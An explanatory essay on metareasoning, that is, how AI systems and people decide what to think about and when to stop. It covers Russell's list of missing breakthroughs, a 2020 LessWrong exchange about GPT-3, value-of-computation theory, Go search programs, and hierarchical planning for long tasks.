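# Managing mental activity for long-term planning: how well AI systems allocate their own reasoning effort

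## What is "managing mental activity", and who said language models had made no progress on it?

Managing mental activity means choosing what to think about next, how long to think about it, and when to stop and act. Researchers also call it metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. Someone planning a house move, for example, doesn't have time to think through every question. It makes sense to think first about which flat to take, because that affects nearly everything else, and to leave the curtains until the windows can be measured. Choosing between hiring a van and a removal firm probably deserves an evening and a few quotes, but probably not a second evening, because the difference in price is smaller than the value of the time. At some point the person has to stop planning and start packing. The phrase "managing mental activity" comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist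 at the University of California, Berkeley, who in 2019 included it in a short list of breakthroughs that artificial intelligence still needed.

Managing mental activity is a different skill from thinking well. Someone planning a move may compare removal firms perfectly but still botch the move, because they spent the whole week on that comparison and never asked when their old lease ends. This skill hardly matters for a two-minute puzzle, but it may matter a great deal for a project of many months, where there are more things to think about and most aren't worth the time. Theorists measure whether a piece of thinking is worthwhile by its value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision minus the time and effort the thinking takes.

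In 2020, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a long-standing topic, judged that language models had made no progress on managing mental activity for long-term planning. He was writing a few months after OpenAI published its model GPT-3, and he did not expect later models to gain this ability through better text prediction.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes GPT-3 and similar models as very large neural networks trained to predict the next word in a sequence. Developers train the network on this task, called next-token prediction, by showing it an enormous quantity of existing text, comparing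 its guesses with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusting it to make the right tokens more probable.

The loss is the average error of those guesses. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that really came next, then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. To reach a loss of zero, a model would have to be certain and right every time, which is impossible on real text because it is partly unpredictable. The formula does not refer to planning or the use of time. If a model trained this way has any skill at managing its thinking, it learned that skill because the skill helped it predict the next token.

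In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Russell gives the game of Go, with its 10¹⁷⁰ positions, as an example of how large a problem the method can handle. Developers now apply it to language models too. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate thinking, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A longer trace means more computation spent on the question, so we can ask fairly literally whether a reasoning model thought for too long, or about the wrong thing. Reasoning models came years after the 2020 discussion, so its participants had none to examine.

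Russell defines an agent broadly, as anything that perceives and acts, which includes a thermostat. People who work with language models use the word more narrowly, for a model that acts in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, sees the result and chooses again. The harness is the software that provides this loop and the model's tools and memory. It partly makes up for the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, a few pages of prose, and could not use anything earlier unless a program or person fed it back in.

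So when such an agent divides its effort sensibly over a long job, the credit may belong to the model, the harness, or the programmer who instructed the agent, through the harness, to make a to-do list first.

### Russell's list

Russell set out his list in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book mostly about how to keep advanced AI under human control. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, reports its view of progress as follows. Some people estimate the arrival of human-level AI by asking when computers will match the processing power of a brain. Russell thinks this looks in the wrong place, because the bottleneck is in algorithms and not in hardware. Several conceptual breakthroughs have to come first, and four of them are:

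- language and common sense;
- cumulative learning, the counterpart in a machine of the way human cultures build up knowledge;
- discovering actions;
- managing mental activity, which Shah glosses as the metacognition needed to prioritise what to think about next.

How long these would take was unclear, and so was whether the list was complete, but Russell held them to be necessary.

The house move gives a rough idea of how the items differ. Reading the lease takes language and common sense. Cumulative learning is knowing from earlier moves, one's own and other people's, that broadband has to be ordered weeks ahead. "Discovering actions" is less obvious, and summaries of the book label it differently. Shah has "discovering hierarchy", and others have "discovering new action sets". It means coming up with the units people use to plan a move, such as "pack the kitchen" or "give notice", which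 are larger than single muscle movements. Managing mental activity is deciding which of these things to think about this evening.

Russell had long been interested in this topic. In 1991 he and Eric Wefald published *Do the Right Thing*, a book on limited rationality, which concerns how a reasoner should behave when it cannot think everything through.

Shah did not accept that researchers had to work out the concepts on Russell's list before powerful AI systems could exist. He could imagine such systems arising from learning alone, and he took this to be the unstated belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. His view is compatible with Russell's claim that a capable system must be able to manage its mental activity. Enough training on the right tasks might produce that ability without any researcher designing it, in which case Russell would be right that it is necessary but wrong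 about how it would arise.

Russell's view had changed little by the spring of 2022. In *If We Succeed* he calls it overly optimistic to suppose that more data or computing power will be enough. He points out that the language systems of the day took in thousands of times more text in a few days than any person ever reads, yet their understanding was still brittle and often parrot-like. The breakthroughs he names, besides language understanding, are decision-making over long timescales and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. He does not list managing mental activity by name, though decisions over long timescales are where one would expect to need it most. He also thought it likely that in the coming decade AI would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards systems built from modules based on logic and probability, though he admitted that many colleagues disagreed. Russell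 thus still expected the route that Shah had thought possible to fall short.

### Would one weak item hold back all the rest?

In February 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, Sammy Martin (2020) asked in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* what would happen if AI gained some of the missing abilities on Russell's list but not others. His broader question was whether AI would improve along a single trend, perhaps a very steep one, or would at some point jump to a new and faster mode of growth.

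Martin argues that most technologies improve without jumps because they consist of many small innovations and work tolerably well with a few missing. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows in most respects and improved over centuries. His main exception is nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction needs all its parts in place. A Manhattan Project with the centrifuges but without the methods for simulating the implosion would have produced mostly useless metal. If intelligence resembles guns, one poor component makes a machine somewhat worse, but if it resembles nuclear weapons, the machine may be of little use until the last component arrives, and then improve very suddenly.

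Martin imagined an AI with good perception, good language comprehension, cumulative learning and the ability to discover new actions, but with a merely adequate or even bad ability to manage its mental activity. He asked how capable it would be compared with an AI that was good at everything. According to Martin, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would say it was reasonably capable, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that had long expected sudden progress, would say it was much less capable.

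According to Martin, MIRI's case has a conceptual part, about the nature of general intelligence, and an empirical part, based on comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains but very different abilities, which might suggest that a small missing piece makes an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so their failure at those things tells us little about what a slightly weaker mind could do if someone had optimised it to be useful. He finds the conceptual arguments too murky to be persuasive.

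Martin presented these as his reconstructions of what other people think. He had posted nearly the same passage in an earlier comment, where he ended by asking whether he was on the right track. His own intuition fell between the two positions. He thought a system strong in most items on the list but weak in one would be much more capable than the AI of 2020 and less capable than a very advanced one, but he did not know how seriously to take this intuition.

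In the post, Martin also added to Russell's list a couple of abilities that machines already had but that someone might have listed as missing in 1960. In the earlier comment, he named them as efficient logical reasoning from known facts, and perception and object recognition. So machines do sometimes gain abilities that people list as missing. He also included a list from the research group AI Impacts of things that various critics had said current methods lacked: causal models, compositionality, symbolic rules, hierarchical structure, transfer learning and common sense. None of these concerns choosing what to think about. Failure to manage mental activity was a much less standard complaint against deep learning than lack of common sense, which may partly explain why few people were checking for this ability when GPT-3 came out.

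### The exchange of autumn 2020

In another LessWrong discussion that year, Martin went through the list again, this time taking GPT-3 into account. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, had coped with hidden information, which suggested that partial knowledge was not a fundamental obstacle. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without specific training, which might be similar evidence that language comprehension was not a fundamental obstacle either. That would leave cumulative learning, discovering action sets and managing mental activity.

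The "no progress" verdict came a little later, in a discussion of *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) submitted this paper on 28 October 2020. It studies how the loss of models that predict the next element of a sequence falls as the models grow, for text and other kinds of data. The pseudonymous writer gwern (2020) posted a link to it the next day, and the discussion took place in the comments. The two main participants were very likely Martin and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting and whose conversations with Martin had contributed to the February post. I infer this because one participant refers to a question Kokotajlo had asked on LessWrong, and the other works from Russell's four items as Martin had.

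Kokotajlo asked where human performance would fall on the paper's graphs. Martin was puzzled by what the answer was supposed to show, since a machine might match people at predicting text and remain very unlike them otherwise. He pictured a "GPT-6" that was almost at human level on prediction and very strange to talk to, something like an articulate amnesiac with a good short-term memory. (This "GPT-6" was imaginary, GPT-3 scaled up by a few generations and still a text predictor. It has nothing to do with GPT-6 Astra, the product that OpenAI began to release in September 2026.)

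Martin said that if the curves continued and Russell's other milestones were not reached first, the result would be an excellent text generator that was not an agent and could not plan for the long term. Two or perhaps three breakthroughs would remain. He thought GPT had made progress on language and some on cumulative learning, though it might need help from reinforcement learning with the latter. He saw "none at all" on managing mental activity for long-term planning or on discovering new action sets. He also saw no reason why trivial extensions of GPT should do better, because these problems seemed to him as hard as language comprehension.

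The verdict is plausible as a description of GPT-3, though Martin offered no test for it and no agreed test existed. The forecast depends heavily on what "trivial" means. Reinforcement learning on top of a trained predictor might count as a trivial extension or as one of the missing breakthroughs, and someone who wanted to defend the forecast could choose between them after seeing the results.

Kokotajlo agreed that human-level prediction and human-level intelligence were different, and that the first might arrive long before the second. But he thought the two could well arrive together. A text predictor that was not an agent might be fairly easy to retrain as one, or developers could build it into a larger system that used tree search. He also said that a predictor good enough to automate many jobs would attract investment, which might pay for the remaining work towards human-level intelligence.

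Their disagreement came to center on tree search. In a game, this method starts from the current position and considers the legal moves, then the possible replies to each, and so on, so the possible futures branch like a tree. The tree is far too large to examine in full, so the program uses estimates of how good each position is to decide which branch to explore next. When time runs out, it plays the move that has come out best. This is a small case of managing mental activity using a fixed rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combined this kind of search with a network that predicted the chance of winning. Kokotajlo reasoned that if you replaced the network with a GPT-6, the resulting system would be "probably pretty agentic".

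Martin expected such a system to have humanlike language comprehension and "incredibly dumb agentive behaviour", because the search could not use the intelligence in the language model. He suspected people found this hard to believe because in humans, the only example we have, language and purposeful action always go together. He also thought AlphaZero was a misleading precedent, because Go has a small, fixed set of moves, which is ideal for a tree search. A planner in the real world would face a continuous range of actions, and sets of possible actions that were unknown and kept changing. For a goal like those people pursue over decades, it would have to look ahead through millions of steps, each a single piece of text or exchange. That seemed to him at least as hard as building the predictor.

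This is partly right. A rule for choosing which branch to examine next is no help until there are branches to choose from, so outside games, managing mental activity depends partly on discovering actions. The point about millions of steps is weaker. People planning the next twenty years do not look ahead one sentence at a time, and there is no obvious reason why a search has to. It could work over descriptions of large steps ("sell the flat", "find a school"), which a language model can write. Neither writer had evidence on whether a language model can tell which of these steps are worth thinking about.

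Both qualified their claims. Martin allowed that combining search, a GPT and some reinforcement learning might produce something that behaves like an agent in a domain with fairly constrained actions, perhaps persuasion. He thought a very good predictor could be transformative within ten years in the way that nuclear power was, but not the Industrial Revolution. He also conceded that nobody has a clear idea of how modular intelligence is, so a text predictor might surprise everyone with humanlike planning.

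Martin and Kokotajlo were both discussing what would happen when some successor to GPT-3 predicted text as well as a human. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* later reported two experiments comparing people with language models on ordinary web text. One measured how often the top guess was right, and the other measured perplexity, which is the loss in another form. People did consistently worse than even relatively small language models, so GPT-3 had very probably already passed human level at its training task when the two were writing. Kokotajlo had said beforehand that such a result would more or less refute the idea that predicting internet text as well as a person requires general intelligence. The result supports Martin on that point, since human-level prediction had arrived without humanlike planning. It has no bearing on Kokotajlo's other suggestion,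 that a good predictor might be easy to retrain into an agent.

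## How should a machine decide what to think about next?

The idea that thinking should be worth the time it takes is several decades older than language models. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program could choose which lines of play to examine by estimating how much examining each one would improve its move. J. E. Matheson published much the same idea that year in a paper on the economics of analysis, according to the history in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good later distinguished two kinds of rationality. A type I rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), as if thinking took no time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, quotes Good's definition of type II rationality as "the maximization of expected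 utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Russell and Wefald built a general theory on this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation. In the simplest case, where the reasoner does one piece of thinking and then acts,

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of thinking.

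The "best action now" is the one that looks best on present beliefs. Suppose the person moving house has to choose between two flats. Flat A is worth 10 to her. Flat B is worth 16 if the lease allows her dog and 0 if it doesn't, and she thinks the chances are even. B is worth 8 on average, so if she had to choose at once she would take A. If she reads the lease first, half the time she will find that it allows her dog and take B, and otherwise she will take A. This raises her expected result from 10 to (16 + 10)/2 = 13. If reading the lease takes time worth 1 to her on the same scale, it has a value of 3 − 1 = 2. If it takes time worth 4, it has a value of −1, and she should take A without reading it.

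The whole gain comes from the chance that she will change her mind. If B were worth either 7 or 9, its average would still be 8, but reading the lease would be useless because she would take A in both cases. Russell makes the same point with a board game in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*. One move is a certain draw, and another will probably lose but might win. Thinking more about the draw is a waste of time, but the worse-looking move deserves some thought because it is the only one that could change the decision. Whether an option deserves more thought therefore depends partly on how good it looks and partly on how uncertain its value is.

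A principle also attributed to Good holds that a rational person never turns down free information, since at worst she can ignore it and do what she already planned. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the principle as lore among people who reason with probabilities. By the same reasoning, a machine would never have a reason to stop thinking if thinking took no time or computation. But the principle assumes that whoever gets the information draws the right conclusions from it. A machine that sometimes abandons a correct answer after further reasoning could do worse by thinking longer, even if the extra thinking used no resources.

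### Why looking one thought ahead fails

Most thinking takes many small steps, but the formula above values each step as if it were the last, which can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose flat A is now worth 13, and flat B is worth 24 if the lease allows the dog and the piano fits up the stairs, and 0 otherwise. The two conditions are independent, each has a 50% chance of being met, and checking either one costs 1.

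If she checks the lease and it forbids dogs, B is worth nothing and she takes A. If it allows dogs, B is worth 12 on average because it still depends on the stairs, and she still takes A. Checking the lease never changes her choice, so the formula values it at −1. Measuring the stairs has the same value. A rule that looks one thought ahead therefore stops here and takes flat A.

A better plan is to check the lease first and measure the stairs only if the lease allows the dog. With probability 1/4 both facts hold and she gets 24 instead of 13, so the expected gain is 11/4 = 2.75. She always makes the first check and makes the second half the time, so the checks subtract 1.5 on average and the plan is worth 1.25 overall. Committing to both checks from the start would subtract 2 and be worth only 0.75, so part of the plan's value comes from being able to stop after the first check.

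Russell and Wefald's full definition allows for this. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) states it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. By this definition, checking the lease is worth 1.25. The one-step formula approximates this value and is much easier to calculate.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, provided the reasoner has the right probabilities and penalties for computation. Whenever the rule continues, the optimal policy would continue too. They also tested several rules on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown chances of success. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single further computation could change the choice, so it stopped. A rule they call "blinkered" did best. It considers any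 number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. It would solve the problem of the flats, since both checks are about flat B.

Even the one-step rule can work much better than not managing the thinking. Russell and Wefald used it to control an Othello program in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, although they showed in the same paper that the rule's assumption is untenable in general. The program played against one using alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which skips only branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. The program using the one-step rule, which selected computations by their estimated value, won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

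### Treating thoughts as moves

The plan for the flats solves a decision problem of its own, in which the moves are thoughts. Hay and colleagues write such problems as a Markov decision process, which is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty. Its parts are as follows:

- A state is everything the reasoner has found out so far.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus one action that stops the thinking and acts.
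- Each computation costs c and leads to a new state, which depends on what the reasoner finds.
- Stopping ends the process and pays the expected value of whichever option then looks best.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Let N be the number of computations that the policy does before stopping, and let μᵢ be the expected value of option i at that point. The policy's score is then the expected value of

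maxᵢ μᵢ − cN.

For a small problem, we can find the best policy by working backwards. If the lease allows the dog, measuring the stairs leads to 24 or 13 with equal chance, which averages 18.5, or 17.5 after subtracting 1 for the check. That is better than stopping with 13, so she measures. If the lease forbids the dog, she stops with 13. Checking the lease at the start therefore leads to 17.5 or 13 with equal chance, which averages 15.25, or 14.25 after subtracting 1 for that check. Stopping at once gives 13, so checking the lease is worth 1.25, as before.

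Hay and colleagues show from this model that the optimal policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. For the second pair of flats, knowing everything would be worth 2.75, so at a cost of 1 no good plan averages more than 2.75 checks, and at a cost of 3 she shouldn't check anything. The limit applies only to the average, and Hay and colleagues also show that a single decision can take more. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the reasoner can simulate another to find out whether it succeeds a third or two thirds of the time. If successes and failures keep coming out equal, the reasoner is as unsure as at the start, and another simulation is as worthwhile as the first. An unlucky reasoner can therefore do more computation than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any point, so one very long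 deliberation is weak evidence of bad management.

The best thing to think about also depends on what other options are available. In another of their examples, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case. Examining either costs 0.2, and there is a third option of known value. If the third option is worth 0, the reasoner should examine option 1 first. It is currently inclined to take option 2, and even the bad result of 0.25 would beat the third option, so examining option 2 first would not by itself change that choice. If the third option is worth 1, the reasoner should examine option 2 first, because it could switch to the third option if the result is bad. Therefore, no method can be optimal in general if it gives every question its own fixed score and works down the list, as people do with a to-do list sorted once by importance.

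### Who decides how long to decide?

Working backwards quickly becomes impractical. If a choice depends on n yes-or-no facts, each of which may be true, false or still unknown, there are 3ⁿ possible states. Two facts give nine states and twenty give about 3.5 billion, even if the choice is still between two flats. Cleverer methods help in special cases, but probably not in general. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm considered a reasoner that must divide its time among several problems and has a program for each that gives better answers the longer it runs. They proved that choosing the best division is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Two related problems are at least as hard: choosing which of several possible actions to investigate, even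 when evaluating each one is extremely simple, and choosing a limited number of checks to find out what situation one is in. The second is probably harder still in its general form.

An agent that tried to choose its thoughts perfectly could spend more effort choosing than the original problem required. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfect metareasoning is seldom useful, because it also takes time and is often harder than the problem it is supposed to help solve.

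This leads to an old objection, that if one should think about how long to think, one should apparently also think about how long to think about that. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She can deliberate about the amount in various ways, so a fuller description of her problem includes the choice among them. She can also choose among ways of making that choice, and so on without end. Each new level seems to improve on the last for the same reason that the first one did, but the effort of solving the problem rises rapidly with every level, and the benefit soon dwindles. Some theorists have tried to define what is rational at the limit of the infinite series, but according to the paper, such limits probably have little to do with the problems that limited agents face.

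Russell and Subramanian respond by looking for the best program for a machine to run, rather than the best sequence of thoughts for each decision, as in Good's type II rationality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the environment where it has to work. Such a program must exist, as Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence*, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs. While it runs, the program follows a built-in rule instead of working out how long to spend deciding how long to think, and the rule is good if the program as a whole does well. For example, a chess programmer who limits a program to looking eight moves ahead settles the question in advance for every game it will play.

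Russell and Subramanian have less to offer on how to find the program. They construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility. For anything more complicated, a designer can build in a rough policy or let the machine learn one. Russell's Othello program learned part of its metareasoning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he recalls playing it the next day and feeling that it had become a lot smarter. Researchers have since trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation, as Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*.

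I think this reply resolves the regress, but it shifts the computation to training the policy, which may take an enormous amount. That is reasonable if the machine then uses the policy for millions of decisions. The policy also depends on the environments in which it was learned. A rule that has worked well for chess positions might be a poor guide to planning a house move, and a machine that can't reconsider the rule can't detect the mismatch.

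Judging whole programs also means tolerating some bad decisions. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a traveller who books the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, has at least three stars, is within five miles and includes breakfast. This method will sometimes lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. The paper holds that her method can be rational even when it leads her to book the room she has less reason to choose. Similarly, a few wasted or missing thoughts are weak evidence that a machine manages its reasoning badly, so a test of metareasoning needs many tasks.

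### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go programs that use Monte Carlo tree search are probably the best-known machines that choose what to think about. They judge moves by simulating many continuations of the game, and they use the results so far to choose which continuation to try next. Since 2006, many programs have made this choice with a rule called UCT, which comes from the mathematics of choosing among slot machines. A gambler wants to play the slot machines that have paid well, but also to try the ones she knows little about.

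Hay and colleagues argue that gambling is a poor comparison. A gambler loses money each time she plays a bad machine, but a program loses nothing extra by simulating a bad move, since all simulations take about the same amount of computation. UCT is therefore too reluctant to examine moves that currently look weak. It also has no rule for stopping, because it is based on mathematics for a gambler who plays forever. They tested an alternative by modifying Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose simulations of its next move by their estimated value. It stopped when no further simulation seemed worthwhile and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very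 many, the saved simulations were of little use. This is decent evidence that it helps to estimate the value of thinking explicitly, although the UCT version was not the strongest form of Pachi, and the researchers had to tune the penalty for each simulation by experiment.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added learned judgement to this kind of search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its two sorts of neural network, a value network that evaluates positions and a policy network that suggests moves. The researchers trained them on games between human experts and on games the program played against itself. In each simulation, AlphaGo goes down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average result of earlier simulations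 of that move. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves the policy network rates as more likely and shrinks each time the program tries the move. AlphaZero uses a similar rule but learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither program calculates the value of a computation, but the two numbers roughly correspond to Russell's two considerations, how good an option looks and how uncertain it is.

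AlphaGo has to be selective about which moves it explores. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Russell says that it looks 40 to 60 moves ahead, and that considering every possibility to that depth would mean examining about 10²⁰⁰ of them. Its search tree is wide near the start, where many moves might be good, and narrows as the program abandons the bad ones. But metareasoning explains only part of AlphaGo's strength. Russell says that a version that only evaluates the position after each legal move, without searching further, still plays at a professional level. A program can play very well mainly because it evaluates positions well, so performance alone is an unreliable measure of how well it manages its reasoning.

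AlphaGo also chooses only which line of play to examine next. Its designers decided nearly everything else, including the goal, the possible moves (the legal ones), the single kind of thought available to it (simulating a line and evaluating the result) and the formula for choosing among lines. Planning a house move, by contrast, requires several quite different kinds of thinking.

Russell found AlphaGo slightly disappointing for a related reason. People manage the complexity of Go by dividing the board into regions that affect one another only weakly, thinking about each region separately, and then considering how they interact. He compares this to writing a paper without thinking about the shopping, except to remember that the shops close at a certain time. Researchers had expected a program to need something similar to play Go well, and had expected to learn methods useful outside games.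 AlphaGo succeeded with a single search tree and a design that Russell considers not very different from the chess and draughts programs of earlier decades. Researchers therefore learned little from it about dividing up a problem, which matters a great deal for long plans.

### How people ration their planning

In one of the studies of human thinking that Oh and Gobet review, Callaway and colleagues tested in 2022 whether people plan in the way the theory recommends. Each participant moved a cartoon spider through a web of 17 positions, making three moves per round. Every position except the start hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely, and points counted towards a cash bonus. Participants could click on a position to see its value, but had to wait three seconds after each click. They could stop clicking and start moving whenever they liked. Because thoughts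 can't be observed directly, the clicks stood in for thoughts about the future, and the waiting for the time and effort that thinking takes. Even this small game has over four billion possible patterns of revealed values, each a separate state in the problem of what to look at next.

The researchers calculated the optimal policy and compared it with what 95 people did over 25 rounds each. On average, people earned 0.92 points per round less than the optimal policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. They used 81.5% of their clicks to explore whichever path looked best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They tended to stop once the best path was well ahead of the next best. The optimal policy does this too, but gives the size of the lead considerably more weight.

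A second experiment, with 298 people, tested whether people change their approach when the task changes. The web now had four separate routes of five steps each. For one group, the large gains and losses came only at the first step of a route, and people tended to check the beginnings of several routes before looking further along any of them. For another group, the large values were all at the far end, and people tended to follow one route to its end, mostly ignoring small losses on the way. Each approach was close to optimal for its own version of the task and clearly worse for the other. In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere from the start, and when the largest values were at the end, they mostly looked there first and planned backwards.

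People had one persistent bias, toward looking at positions in the order the spider would reach them. In the version of the third experiment where large values could be anywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. This reduced their earnings very little. The one-step rule generally earned less than the optimal policy and predicted people's behavior poorly, so people were apparently looking more than one thought ahead.

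The participants were probably using policies that they had learned or already had, as the reply to the regress would suggest, rather than solving a problem with four billion states in their heads. The researchers could not explain how people arrived at such good policies so quickly. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants knew the rules and the possible values, the screen kept showing everything they had found out, and nothing unexpected happened to the spider. They also got immediate feedback and had 25 attempts, whereas most people get far fewer chances to practise a decision such as moving house.

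## What makes a long plan harder to think about than a short one?

The people guiding the cartoon spider planned only a few steps ahead. Russell has compared a game of Go with a human life, both of which involve many more steps. A Go player has a couple of hundred legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts a couple of hundred turns. A person has about 600 muscles and can activate each of them perhaps ten times a second. That makes 6,000 activations a second, about 190 billion a year, and nearly four trillion over a twenty-year plan.

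The number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of steps. Two hundred options at each of 200 turns would give 200²⁰⁰ sequences of moves, or about 10⁴⁶⁰. If each of 600 muscles is either on or off in a given tenth of a second, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations for that moment alone, or about 10¹⁸⁰, more than the number of positions in Go.

Russell points out that nobody plans in muscle actuations. Someone who decides to walk to the estate agent relies on habit to move the muscles. The length of a plan therefore depends on the units in which the planner thinks. A three-week house move is about eleven billion actuations, perhaps fifty errands, or one item on a list of things to do this year.

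A Go player also sees the whole board and knows all the rules, whereas a person planning their life has to infer much of their situation from scattered evidence and learn many of the rules along the way. Perfect play is out of reach even on a chessboard, which Russell describes as a tiny, simple and fully observable slice of the world.

### Planning in outline

The usual remedy for length is hierarchy, which means deciding on a few large steps first and then working out each one. Suppose a plan has 16 steps with ten options at each. There are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a computer that evaluated a million of them a second would need over 300 years to finish. Now group the steps into four stages of four, and suppose that each stage has ten possible results to aim for. This gives 10⁴ outlines. Once the planner has chosen an outline, it looks for the best way to carry out each stage, which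 means going through 10⁴ short sequences four times. The total is

10⁴ + 4 × 10⁴ = 50,000 evaluations,

which would take the same computer a twentieth of a second.

Most of the saving comes from working on the stages separately, rather than from choosing the outline first. Even a planner that could not tell good outlines from bad ones, and refined all 10,000, would need only about 400 million evaluations, which would take less than seven minutes. But if the details of one stage affect what is possible in another, the planner has to consider the stages together, and the number of evaluations can rise back towards 10¹⁶.

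Hierarchy therefore helps only if the planner can refine a good outline one stage at a time without the stages conflicting. For the person moving house, the cheapest way to leave the old flat may be to give four weeks' notice today, while the best new flat comes free in six weeks. Each choice is best for its own stage, but together they leave her with nowhere to live for two weeks.

A long-established way of planning in outline is the hierarchical task network, a library of tasks with recipes for breaking each one into smaller tasks. "Move house" might have one recipe using a removal firm and another using a hired van. The planner picks a recipe, then a recipe for each of its parts, and so on until only actions it can carry out directly remain. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another recipe. This works well where experts know good recipes, but someone usually has to write the library.

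Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, brought larger steps into reinforcement learning. They extended the notion of an action to include what they call options, which are policies for acting over a period of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. An option specifies the situations in which the agent can start it, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. Because the agent keeps responding to what happens, it can still go to lunch if the lift is out of order. If an option earns rewards r₁ to r_k over k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected value of

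r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s′).

V(s′) is the value of the state where the option ends, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An agent that knows this value and where the option tends to end can treat lunch as a single step.

A planner still needs to know what a large step can achieve before it has settled the details. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007) found that researchers had written little about this, and proposed describing a large step by all the states that some way of carrying it out can reach. "Find a new flat" might lead to a lease that starts on the 1st, the 8th or the 15th. The planner will choose the date itself, so it can count on getting whichever of the three suits the rest of the plan. The paper calls this description "angelic" because the planner settles the uncertainty in its own favour. The planner can't count on the old landlord returning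 the deposit, because it doesn't make that choice.

Working out exactly which states an outline can lead to is often too hard, so the planner uses a lower and an upper approximation. The lower set contains only states that the planner can certainly reach, and the upper set contains every state that it might reach. If the lower set includes the goal, some detailed version of the outline works and the planner can commit to it. If the upper set excludes the goal, no version works, and the planner can drop the outline without examining any details. More thought could change the decision only when the goal is in the upper set but not the lower one, and the planner can check this with little computation.

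After committing to an outline, such a planner can work backwards from the goal and choose the state each stage should end in, so that each stage becomes a separate problem. The person moving house would fix a date that suits both leases before looking into either. But the guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the large steps. If the lower set for "find a new flat" wrongly includes a lease from the 1st, the planner may commit to a plan that nobody can carry out.

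A planner also needs a way to acquire the large steps. In the Future of Life Institute podcast conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell imagines a 12-year-old who decides to understand the laws of physics. Planning for this is much more feasible with the idea of "doing a PhD", which has parts such as taking a course and reading a book. Russell argues that people could not form plans of any length without such a library of words and actions at many levels, and that AI researchers did not really understand how a machine could build and use one.

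Language models now learn much of this vocabulary from their training text. But a model can use the phrase "do a PhD" without being able to predict whether a particular 12-year-old could carry out the plan, so its outlines may look sensible but fail on the details.

### What to leave vague, and when to think again

Someone with a short plan can work out every detail before acting, but doing this with a long plan is usually a mistake. Suppose the person moving house could spend two hours deciding where the furniture will go, and that this would save her three hours on moving day. She has found a flat, but there is an even chance that the landlord will choose another tenant. If she does the work now, she spends two hours to save an average of 1.5, a net loss of half an hour. If she waits until she has signed the lease, she gains an hour. A distant detail deserves early attention mainly when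 it could affect an early decision. For example, she should measure the stairs now, because whether her piano fits could change which flat she takes.

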